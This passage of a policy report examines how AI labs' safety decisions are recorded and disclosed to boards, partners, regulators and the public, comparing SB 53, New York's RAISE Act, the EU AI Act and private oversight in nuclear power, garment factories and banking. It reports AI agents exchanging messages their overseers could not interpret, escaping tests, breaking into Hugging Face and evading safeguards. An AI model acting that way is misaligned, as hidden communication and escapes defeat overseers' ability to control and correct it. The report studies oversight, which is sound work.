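The same limit affects OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). It belongs to the nonprofit, which controls the public benefit corporation (PBC) and is not its subsidiary. Microsoft and the PBC's other shareholders therefore probably can't demand the SSC's minutes, only what the committee sent to the PBC's board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are better placed to get the minutes, because they supervise charities and have their own agreements with OpenAI.

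### One failed test, two sets of records

Suppose a Delaware lab whose board has a safety committee plans to release a model on 15 June. On 1 June, a tester finds that the model gives working help with computer break-ins in 9% of attempts, above the lab's published limit of 2%.

In one version, a safety executive sends the committee a three-page paper the next day. The committee meets on 4 June and votes to delay the release until the lab has fixed the problem. The minutes record the 9% result and one director's doubts about the proposed fix. On 12 June a new test gives 1.5%, and the committee approves the release.

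In the other version, the executive phones a contact at the lab's cloud partner. At a briefing on 4 June, a slide reads "mitigations are in progress", and someone from the partner takes notes. After the new test, the partner's executive texts "Comfortable if you are", and the lab releases the model.

The public may be equally safe whether oversight runs through formal boards or informal partner channels, but the two leave very different records. The retention periods below are rough estimates of common practice.

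| Document | Who holds it | Probably kept for | Lab's director | Lab's shareholder | Attorney general or court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results (both versions) | Lab | Years, if archived | Yes | Only with a compelling need | Yes |
| Committee paper | Lab | Years, with the minutes | Yes | Yes, with some evidence of wrongdoing | Yes, except legal advice |
| Committee minutes | Lab | Life of the company | Yes | Yes, with some evidence of wrongdoing | Yes, except legal advice |
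| Log of the phone call | Lab and partner | Months | Lab's copy | Very unlikely | Yes, if it survives |
| Briefing slides | Lab, perhaps partner | Months or years | Yes | Only with a compelling need | Yes |
| Partner's notes | Partner | Whatever the partner decides | No | No | Yes, from the partner |
| Text message | Two executives | Until someone deletes it | Perhaps | Very unlikely | Yes, if it survives |

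An attorney general would normally need an investigation to demand these documents, and a court would need a lawsuit to order the company to produce them. A company must preserve relevant records once it expects a lawsuit, but by then it may have lawfully deleted the text message and the phone log.

A shareholder also needs evidence of wrongdoing, which must generally exist when the shareholder demands the records, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Signals Flexibility in Section 220 Actions*. If nobody outside the lab hears about a failed test, no shareholder will know to ask for the minutes. Even a shareholder who obtains the minutes may have to keep them confidential.

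Suppose criminals use the model in a serious attack that August. An investigator with the committee's papers could see what the directors knew, what worried them and why they approved the release. In the partner version, the investigator would still have the test results but would have to ask people what they remembered about the decision.

Memory is a poor substitute for written records. In a case that Renck describes, directors gave conflicting testimony about whether they had discussed a subject at a two-day meeting. The agenda and slides included the subject, and the judge concluded that the board was unlikely to have "skipped an entire section".

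### Bland minutes and revealing texts

Formal records can also contain very little information. A committee might spend two hours arguing about the failed test and then approve minutes that read "The committee discussed the model's readiness". Strine (2024), who as chief justice had presided over the Marchand case, wrote that courts expect minutes to cover the material factors and include the key documents behind a decision. A board has good reason to follow this advice if it did its job well, but may prefer a single vague sentence if it did not.

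Involving lawyers can make board papers harder to obtain. Legal privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, so a company can black out parts of its minutes. If attorneys lead the review of an incident, much of the best analysis may be privileged. Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so the 9% result would not become secret just because someone reported it to a lawyer. Sharing legal advice with a partner can destroy the privilege, so a court might obtain a partner's notes more easily than a committee's discussion with its attorneys.

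Informal messages can be far more candid than minutes. Boeing's chief technical pilot texted a colleague about the 737 MAX software, "so basically I lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", and later boasted by email of his "jedi mind tricks". The texts between Altman and Microsoft's executives revealed more about the choice of OpenAI's directors than any official statement had.

But outsiders waited two and a half years to learn which candidates were ruled out in those texts, and the messages became public only because Elon Musk could afford a long lawsuit.

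The prospect of a lawsuit may still make executives behave better, but it may also lead them to call instead of text, or to use disappearing messages.

With an audit trail, someone decides in advance what the lab must record, and a checker can read the record while the decision is still open. A checker who read the hypothetical committee's minutes on 5 June could have asked how many dangerous answers the test was likely to miss, while a court reading them in 2029 could only decide who was to blame.

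### Who can enforce a PBC's purpose?

Records are most useful to someone who can act on them. Only shareholders can sue a Delaware PBC's directors for neglecting its stated benefit, and in an unlisted company they need a 2% stake. A stake that size in OpenAI was worth about $10 billion, based on the October 2025 valuation of Microsoft's stake. The investors most able to sue are therefore large backers such as Microsoft, which have strong commercial reasons not to.

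At a publicly listed lab, shareholders never need more than $2 million worth of shares to sue the directors over how they balance safety and profit, so even a fairly small pension fund could qualify.

Winning would be much harder. In the MPower case, the court deferred to directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest. A shareholder would probably need to show that a lab's directors hadn't informed themselves about a danger, and the natural evidence for that is board minutes and papers. If the decision was really made in a conversation with a partner, the shareholder might find only a short board approval and have no easy way to learn how the decision was reached.

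OpenAI's nonprofit has a simpler remedy, which is to remove the PBC's directors. The attorneys general can also enforce the restructuring agreements. Anthropic has no charity above it and has announced no comparable agreement, so enforcement depends more on its shareholders and on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's directors.

### What a contract could add

A lab and its partner could close many of these gaps by contract. The easiest step would be to keep minutes whenever they discuss safety. In two pages, the minutes could list who attended, which test results they saw, what doubts anyone raised and what each company agreed to do. Both companies could approve the text within a week, while people still remembered the meeting.

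Minutes would make some people less candid, and candour is what makes private conversations useful. Lawyers would also worry about creating evidence. The companies could reduce these problems by recording results, objections and decisions instead of every remark, and by not recording ordinary phone calls unless they changed a safety decision.

A written duty to report incidents would go further. It might require the lab to notify its partner within 72 hours whenever a model escaped from a test environment or exceeded a published risk limit, in addition to any report the law required. This would produce some false alarms, and a notice describing an unfixed flaw could help attackers if it leaked.

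Damages would be a weak penalty for missing records, because a partner would struggle to prove how much it had lost because of a missing notice. The contract could instead include a presumption that the lab did not report anything it can't document. This would resemble the inference in the Boeing case and put the burden of proof on the lab, which controls the records.

Partners can also give up or lose contractual rights. Palantir amended the agreement that had let KT4 inspect its books. A lab and a friendly partner could quietly drop a safety clause the same way, so the lab's safety committee should have to approve any change.

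Sending that committee a copy of every incident notice would help directors compare what managers told the partner with what they told the board. Shareholders could also obtain the notice more easily if the committee then made a decision about it. A Boeing director proposed a similar arrangement, in which the Safety Review Board's concerns would go to the audit committee and then the board, but not until months after the second crash.

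Directors who receive a warning can't easily claim later that they didn't know, and ignoring it could breach their duty to monitor. That is a good reason to send the notices, though some company lawyers would oppose sending them for the same reason. A part-time committee with no staff, such as the SSC, could also struggle with the volume and would need someone to sort the notices and pass on the serious ones.

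The lab could reduce the risk of revealing commercial secrets to a competitor by giving the partner a test's result but not the method. The partner would learn that the model had exceeded its limit and which products were affected, while the committee and perhaps an independent auditor would receive the full test. The partner would then have to rely on the auditor to know whether the result was sound.

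Even a well-kept file would normally belong to the two companies, and they could agree to overlook a breach that endangered other people. To prevent that, the contract could give the nonprofit or an attorney general a right to receive the file and enforce the reporting duty. Labs and partners have little commercial reason to offer this, so someone with leverage would probably have to press for it. The attorneys general had that leverage when OpenAI needed their consent to restructure.

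## Can regulators and the public see what partners are told?

Since January 2026, California has required large AI labs to publish some safety documents and send others to the state. The European Union has similar rules and gained the power to fine labs in August. These laws let officials and the public learn about labs' safety without relying on a board or a partner, but they don't require a lab to disclose what it tells its investors or what its investors ask it to do.

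### What labs must publish and report

California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" that covers its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its precautions and its internal governance, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. The developer must review the framework every year, publish changes within 30 days and not lie about whether it complies. The published framework gives outsiders a known standard, which the stakeholder meetings lack.

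The lab must also publish a transparency report with each new model. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the report must summarise the lab's assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and describe any third-party involvement.

Other information goes only to officials. Every three months, the lab must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These reports can be very brief. Under the text published by Counsel Stack, a report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

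State officials can share these reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other agencies. But the public can't obtain them through a records request, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, points out. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of incidents that doesn't name the companies.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But it gives labs only 72 hours to report an incident. The original bill would have let the attorney general read a lab's unredacted safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Under the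 final version, labs instead report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, though Davis Polk notes that the attorney general can still enforce some of the rules.

The EU's AI Act sets broad duties for developers of the most powerful models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives the details. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic signed it because following it is the simplest way to show they comply with the Act. A lab that signs gives the European Commission's AI Office its full safety framework and, before releasing a model, a report on the model's risks and why the lab considers them acceptable. The lab has to publish only summaries of these documents, and only if publishing them helps reduce the risks.

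The code goes further than the American laws in assigning responsibility for safety inside a lab. Under the code, a board committee or another suitably independent body should oversee the largest risks, senior managers should be responsible for handling them, and other staff should be responsible for checking the work. A lab couldn't meet this standard by briefing Microsoft or Amazon, because a partner is neither part of the lab's management nor independent of its commercial interests.

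| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| What the public sees | Framework and a report on each new model | The same | Summaries, where needed |
| What only officials see | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Incident reports | Full framework, model reports and incident reports |
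| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of yearly sales, or €15 million if higher |

The American fines, compared on Mondaq, are tiny for a company of OpenAI's size. The European fine is large enough to matter, since a lab with $20 billion in sales could owe $600 million.

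No federal law had overridden the state laws by early December 2026, but members of Congress had proposed it at least twice that year. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A September draft would do the same, but it would also place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The September draft might be a good trade for safety, since the current state laws don't let any state stop a release. After the midterm elections, Smith expected the patchwork of state laws to continue but thought a federal standard was possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

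### What the laws leave out

The reporting rules are weakest on near misses. Most incidents that California requires labs to report involve serious harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone or causes major property damage, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards also counts, which could cover an escape that hurts nobody. But someone at the lab has to recognise the incident first. The OpenAI team that noticed agents leaving each other messages in May 2026 didn't understand what the messages meant, so the 15-day reporting deadline may not have started before the agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

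The public may also hear about far fewer incidents than a lab knows of. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had told investigators it lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, about a third. Some of the difference may come from how people define losing control, and many of the incidents may have been minor.

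Internal disagreement is even less likely to become public. The hypothetical lab's model failed a hacking test on 1 June and passed a new one on 12 June. The lab's transparency report could accurately give the second result and conclude that the risk was acceptable. It would not have to mention that a director doubted the fix or that a tester distrusted the new test.

A lab's published description of "third-party involvement" might reveal that a partner's engineers had helped assess a model, but not that the partner's chief executive had pressed for an earlier launch. None of these laws would require OpenAI to report a message like the one in which Satya Nadella told Sam Altman that charging for ChatGPT "sooner is best". Nor would they require a lab to report that a partner had urged caution.

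Legal duties can also lead a lab to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European code, alongside its older Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain calls the new document "watered-down". The older framework requires OpenAI to stop developing a model with critical capabilities and to have outsiders test its safeguards. The new one omits the first requirement and replaces the second with a statement that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. It also applies mostly to released models, but the model that behaved worst in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal prototype. OpenAI may have kept the new framework narrow because breaking it could lead to fines, but that leaves the state with the weaker framework to enforce.

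Even so, when a lab publicly promises to publish something, outsiders can notice if it doesn't. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for "loss of control". The group didn't need a source inside OpenAI to make this complaint. If a lab left the same information out of a private stakeholder meeting, people outside the meeting couldn't tell.

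In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy group's review of the company's year, acknowledges that the requests included independent audits and shutdown controls. Auditors who could read internal records might find near misses and disagreements that the current law does not cover. They would also need the lab's correspondence with its partners to learn what investors had asked for.

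### Employees who report problems themselves

Employees can tell a regulator things that neither managers nor partners want to report. SB 53 created "enhanced whistleblower protections", according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The law covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law, or use a contract to stop them from doing so.

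Large labs must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such warnings and share the reports with their directors at least every quarter. This could have helped OpenAI's outside directors in 2022 and 2023, when they were learning of important events by chance. But quarterly reports can come too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than two months after a team first noticed the agents' messages.

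SB 53's whistleblower protection also doesn't cover leaks to the press, even when the information is accurate and alarming. It doesn't cover open letters either, such as the one in which the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in 2026 appealed to the company's safety committee. A Microsoft engineer who works inside OpenAI is not OpenAI's employee, so SB 53 probably doesn't protect that engineer for reporting OpenAI, though California's general whistleblower law might.

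Whistleblowers are better placed to report a hidden test result than to report pressure from an investor. Few safety testers attend meetings with partners, and an investor who asks for a faster launch may not have broken any law. The executives who do hear such requests usually have the most to lose by reporting them.

### OpenAI's annual report on its mission

The restructuring agreements with California and Delaware require OpenAI's public benefit corporation to issue a fully public report on its mission at least once a year. The attorneys general obtained more than Delaware law requires, which is only a report to shareholders every two years. The Fletcher School wrongly describes annual public reporting as something all public benefit corporations must do.

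The restructuring was complete in late October 2025, so the first report was probably due about a year later. Not For Private Gain found no report in early September 2026, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published one by 6 December. It may only be late, since "at least annually" doesn't set a date. For now, there is no official account of what the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) did during its first year under the agreements.

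Not For Private Gain has suggested that OpenAI use the report to explain when and how the SSC delayed models, how it learned of safety incidents and how it responded. It also calls for specific figures on the committee's staff and funding, and for the contract language that defines its powers. These are sensible requests, and Zico Kolter has already answered part of the first in court. But the agreements require only that the report demonstrate progress towards OpenAI's mission, so a document about medical research and charitable grants might comply without mentioning the SSC.

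The attorneys general can ask for more at their regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders. The frequency and content of those meetings aren't public, so they are also private briefings. But a dissatisfied attorney general can issue a subpoena or go to court, which is the important difference from a stakeholder meeting. Bonta did both within two months.

Bonta's lawsuit may make the annual report less informative. The suit names as defendants both the company and the OpenAI Foundation, the charity whose committee is supposed to act as a check on the company. Lawyers for both will probably want to remove anything from the report that could help the state's case.

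### What a stock market listing changes

Regulation Fair Disclosure (Regulation FD), which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2000, restricts what listed companies can tell selected investors in private, but doesn't apply to unlisted companies. If a senior official gives important unpublished information to a shareholder who is likely to trade on it, or to a professional such as a fund manager or stock analyst, the company must publish it at the same time. If the disclosure was accidental, the company must publish the information promptly, usually within a day.

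Suppose a publicly traded lab tells an investor at a briefing that a failed safety test will delay its main model by three months. The news would probably move the share price, so Regulation FD would require the lab to announce it unless the investor had expressly agreed to keep it confidential. With such an agreement, the lab could give the investor the full details without telling the public, though the investor could not lawfully trade on them.

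The rule also covers only some of the people at a stakeholder meeting. It would cover Thrive Capital, an investor, but probably not Apple, which distributes ChatGPT and has no announced stake in OpenAI.

Regulation FD is meant to protect investors from unfair trading, so it isn't well suited to safety. A strange exchange of messages between AI agents might alarm a researcher but seem too minor to affect the share price. A lab can also comply with the rule by telling nobody. Some listed labs may therefore make their partner briefings less informative, while others may sign confidentiality agreements and keep briefing partners as before.

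Anthropic has had to follow these rules since it went public in November 2026. Google and Amazon own shares, so the rules can apply to what Anthropic's executives tell them. As close commercial partners, both companies very likely have confidentiality agreements with Anthropic already.

OpenAI is still unlisted. In June 2026 it became the last of three large AI companies to file confidential paperwork for a possible stock listing, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Not For Private Gain cites reports that OpenAI plans to list in 2027 or sooner. Within days of the filing, 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company's user safety, data practices and protection of children, as Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*.

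A listing would probably reveal more about OpenAI's commercial relationships than about its conversations, as Anthropic's did. *OpenAI Report Card* describes a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. The group learned about those holdings from documents in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Listed companies must disclose significant deals in which their directors or executives have a personal interest, so after a listing, investors would learn about such a deal without a lawsuit.

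The pressure to make money would also increase. Lévesque (2026) argues in *Coming Soon*, a preview of a study of AI companies' structures, that going public will further weaken the companies' incentives to put mission before profit, even as securities law makes them more accountable. A lab that must report results every quarter may be less willing to delay a model. OpenAI could reduce this risk by confirming that the SSC's power to halt a release will continue after it goes public, as Not For Private Gain has asked.

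### What regulators can force companies to reveal

The most detailed public accounts of how labs deal with their partners came from the CMA, the FTC and the lawyers in Musk's lawsuit, all of whom could demand documents. No lab or partner had volunteered anything comparable.

For its study of cloud partnerships, the FTC sent orders to both the labs and their partners and gave them 45 days to respond. It therefore had evidence from both sides of each partnership. If a lab's account of a meeting left out something important, the FTC might find it in the partner's documents. But the FTC did not ask specifically about safety in these orders.

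The safety investigations of 2026 have focused on the labs. On 14 October the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents and safeguards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. California had subpoenaed OpenAI two weeks earlier. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI responded mainly with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications" about selected security incidents. Messages to a partner would count as external communications, so OpenAI may have redacted some of the evidence of what it told Microsoft.

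These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the overall picture. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reported the response of OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, had engaged constructively with the attorney general and was being singled out over a challenge that every major lab had identified. OpenAI has published more about this incident than most companies would. But the state evidently learned of dozens of incidents only after it began asking questions, which is good evidence that compulsory powers add to what companies disclose voluntarily.

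Bonta brought the case under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The penalty for unfair competition is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but the state is also asking the court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models and to take any profits from the alleged violations. Such an order could affect safety much more than a fine under SB 53.

In October 2026 the European Commission also sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about how their models had reached the internet during tests and attacked other organisations. It wanted to know whether any victims were in the EU, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. In early December a spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg had reported that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed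 until January.

The AI Act may not cover what happened, because it exempts research and both companies' models escaped during testing. Lawyers were already contesting the Act's reach when Constantin (2026) wrote *‘AI must remain under human direction’* in October. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks. If the lawyers who doubt this are right, the EU's large fines won't apply to some of the most dangerous work labs do, at least until they release the model.

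No regulator has publicly asked both a lab and its partners what safety information passed between them. The FTC could ask with the kind of order it used in 2024, and the answers would show whether Microsoft or Amazon heard about these incidents before the public did. The public might still have to wait for the findings, since the FTC took a year to publish its first study.

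## What happened when other industries relied on private safety oversight?

Nobody outside OpenAI and its partners can yet tell whether their private briefings have made its models safer. But other industries have relied on private safety oversight for years, and researchers have measured some of the results. American nuclear companies inspect one another's plants thoroughly and keep the grades secret. In Bangladesh, clothing brands that had checked their suppliers privately later signed a binding contract to publish inspections. American bank regulators kept most of their formal orders secret until Congress made them publish them. Comparing these industries helps separate the effects of secrecy from those of informality.

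### Secret grades for nuclear plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission called for strict regulation and said the industry must also set and police its own standards. That December the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). By the end of 1980 every American company operating or building a nuclear plant had joined.

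The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described INPO's methods when it considered them as a model for the oil industry. Every two years, INPO sent about 20 people to each site, some of them permanent staff and others on loan from companies that ran other plants. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two more weeks writing and reviewing their report. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies, and INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5.

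Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 companies and told them every site's grade. A chief executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. One chief executive said the meeting got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer".

The grades also affected insurance. The industry-owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, could look at them at least once a year and charged highly rated plants less. A company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from elsewhere and might have lost its cover, though no company had tried this.

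INPO has no legal power over a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does. Starting in December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the response, so it sent letters, held meetings and inspected again. Its concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. When the owner, Philadelphia Electric, proposed a plan for restarting, INPO convened a panel of industry experts, which condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The episode established INPO's reputation. But by then at least three years had passed since the first reports, and the plant had closed only when a public regulator ordered it to.

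### Did INPO make the plants safer?

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the best-known study of INPO, describes a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the fact that an accident at any nuclear plant could ruin every company in the industry. Officials told Rees that each company had operated in isolation before Three Mile Island. Afterwards, the well-run companies had a selfish reason to care about the badly run ones.

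The plants did become more reliable. *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) followed 47 plants from 1976 to 1991 and estimated the risk that a running plant would have to shut down unexpectedly. Most of these shutdowns began with a scram, a rapid emergency stop that strains the equipment and can turn a small fault into a serious one. Compared with 1976–79, the average risk was 20% lower in 1980–85 and nearly 50% lower in 1986–91, with the riskiest plants improving most.

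It is much harder to say how much of this was due to INPO. The NRC also ordered changes to control rooms and training after the accident, inspected plants more often, and kept several closed for years in the late 1980s. David and colleagues refer to "NRC-led efforts" in their summary. Every company had joined INPO by the end of 1980, so there were no non-members to compare them with.

Some later research suggests that the public regulator may also have improved safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) reports that reactors whose operating licences took longer to review later had fewer reportable safety events. A 1% longer review was associated with about 0.4% fewer events.

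Changes in ownership are a weaker explanation. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that plants became safer after price-regulated utilities sold them to independent power producers. But *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, which corrected problems in this kind of research, found a much smaller effect. Most of the sales also came well after 1991, so they can't explain the earlier improvement.

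INPO probably helped, because its inspectors knew the work and its members had strong reasons to listen. In 2026 the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). But the evidence comes from INPO working alongside a strong regulator, so it doesn't show what INPO would have achieved alone.

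### What secrecy cost the public

INPO's officials had a serious argument for keeping its reports confidential. They said publication would make plants less candid and more defensive, and companies would aim for the legal minimum instead of doing better.

But INPO's secrecy also kept some safety warnings from the public. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a study by Congress's audit office, found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC had decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The NRC was issuing about 90 notices a year, so INPO's warnings replaced roughly one in sixteen of the notices it might otherwise have issued. One of the missing notices would have covered badly adjusted relief valves at three plants. Plants still had to report such events publicly, so outsiders could have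 found many of the facts, but not the NRC's view that other plants might have the same problem.

GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But in 1982 the NRC had cut one type of team inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. The NRC may be making similar cuts now. Camacho reported that Nieh had justified plans for fewer NRC inspections partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture.

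Private oversight that works well can give public officials a reason to do less. An AI lab's directors, or a regulator, could also do less if they assumed that a partner with engineers inside the company had already checked a model.

INPO also depends on companies choosing to join. Of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactor designs, only one belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers in April 2026. Some of the others said they might join later. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO itself, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). Companies that have never run a reactor probably need inspections most, but they have had less time to learn that an accident at one company can hurt the whole industry.

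### From private checks to published inspections in Bangladesh

Before 2013, many large clothing brands ran their own programmes to monitor working conditions at their suppliers in Bangladesh, according to *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024). The brands had plenty of leverage because they could refuse to buy from dangerous factories. Yet in one year labour organisations counted at least 128 deaths and 1,866 injuries in the country's clothing industry. In April 2013, the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 workers.

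European brands responded by signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with trade unions. The five-year contract was legally binding and committed the brands to ensuring that factories had enough money for repairs. It also required public disclosure of every factory, inspection report and repair plan, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*. Brands and unions each had three seats on the steering committee, and the International Labour Organization chose a neutral chair.

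The Accord changed who was accountable as well as what outsiders could see. Under the old checks, factories answered to brands, but no specific body held the brands accountable. The Accord let a union take a brand to binding arbitration. Several American retailers refused to sign, partly because of the arbitration clause and partly because unions were involved.

Regular inspections began in February 2014. In *Bangladesh blowback*, Brown (2014) called them the first genuinely independent factory inspections in any global supply chain. By June, the public inspection reports included photographs of the hazards and deadlines for fixing them, and about a dozen factories had temporarily evacuated because their buildings were unsafe.

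The programme has since grown into an international agreement. At the end of September 2026 it covered 1,766 factories in Bangladesh with 2.8 million workers, and the factories had completed 81% of their required repairs on average, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. Anyone can look up an individual factory's progress. One factory with 2,500 workers had a progress rate of 0%, which is embarrassing for the factory and its customers.

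The programme calculates the repair rate itself, and the rate doesn't measure how many deaths the repairs prevented. But independent researchers James, Miles and colleagues (2018) gave the Accord some credit, concluding in *Regulating factory safety in the Bangladeshi garment industry* that this kind of private regulation can produce good results even without strong support from the state. Five years after the collapse, workers in the monitored factories were safer but still afraid to report problems, according to Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved*.

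### An experiment with 84 factories

The American retailers that had refused to sign the Accord joined other North American brands to form a rival group, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Its 29 members bought from 600 to 700 factories. If a factory failed to make required improvements, every member stopped buying from it. The Alliance suspended 179 factories in five and a half years.

Boudreau used the Alliance to test whether pressure from customers makes workers safer. Bangladeshi law required larger factories to have a safety committee of managers and workers, but the government hardly enforced it. At the start of the experiment, all but one of the factories had a committee on paper, but one in ten of these committees had never met.

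Boudreau randomly chose 41 of 84 factories for the Alliance's programme to enforce the law, while the other 43 had to wait. In the chosen factories, committee members had two days of training and wrote a schedule of tasks. They had to send the Alliance evidence within a few days of finishing each task. The Alliance monitored the factories for six months, sometimes with unannounced visits, and warned that repeated failures could lead to suspension.

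| What Boudreau measured | Effect within about five months |
|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law | Up by 0.22 standard deviations |
| Observed safety conditions and awareness | Up by 0.16 standard deviations |
| Share of workers visiting the factory clinic | Down by 15–16%, in the 62 factories with records |
| Officially recorded injuries | Up slightly, mostly minor ones |
| Wages, employment and productivity | No detectable harm |

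The rise in recorded injuries was probably a good sign. Clinic visits fell, so workers were most likely reporting a larger share of their minor injuries. Similarly, a lab that began to report more near misses after a partner asked about them might look more dangerous while becoming safer. The committees also kept longer minutes and recorded more decisions, which suggests that workers and managers were communicating better.

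The gains were modest and limited to well-managed factories. A few months after the intensive monitoring ended, the committees were still following the law more closely, but the difference in safety conditions was no longer statistically significant. No worker died at any of the factories during the study, so the study can't show whether committees prevent disasters like Rana Plaza. The factories that had to wait were also under the Alliance's ordinary supervision, so Boudreau measured the effect of extra pressure, not the full effect of having customers who care about safety.

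This is still unusually good evidence that commercial partners can make a company safer. The brands enforced a written legal standard through a fixed plan, asked for proof, and could withdraw their orders together.

### When bank regulators had to publish their orders

Bank supervisors are public officials, but much of what they tell banks is confidential. Their experience shows what can happen when oversight becomes less confidential but the overseer's legal powers stay the same.

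When regulators find serious problems at a bank, they can issue a formal enforcement order. Before 1989 they generally kept these orders secret. Then a wave of failures among savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, led Congress to require publication, according to Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny*.

Kleymenova and Tomy (2022), in *Observing Enforcement*, compared orders from before and after regulators had to publish them. Once they had to publish, regulators issued more orders, intervened sooner, and relied more on warning signs the public could see. These changes were stronger in counties where more people read newspapers, which suggests that regulators worried about how they would look if a bank failed and they had done nothing.

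Congress changed other banking rules in the same law, and the crisis alone might have made regulators stricter. Kleymenova and Tomy considered the crisis as an explanation, but a study of one nationwide change can't rule it out completely. The newspaper result makes publicity a more convincing cause, because the law applied everywhere.

Publication also had drawbacks. The orders became longer and more complicated, with more standard wording, much as directors may write blander minutes when they expect shareholders to read them. More seriously, depositors withdrew money from banks that had received orders. Banks that received orders after the change were 36–45% more likely to fail than those that received them before it, and they failed nearly nine months sooner, according to an earlier version of the research reported by Chicago Booth. Some may have been beyond saving, so failing sooner could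 have limited the damage, but others may have failed because the news frightened their customers.

AI labs don't have depositors who can withdraw their money, so publishing a warning is less likely to destroy a lab in a few days. But it could reveal a flaw to attackers before the lab has fixed it. A short delay before publication would remove much of that risk.

### The warnings to Silicon Valley Bank

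The 1989 law covered formal orders, but supervisors also send banks confidential findings. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 in what was then the second-biggest bank failure in American history. The following month its main federal supervisor, the Federal Reserve (2023), published a review of the collapse.

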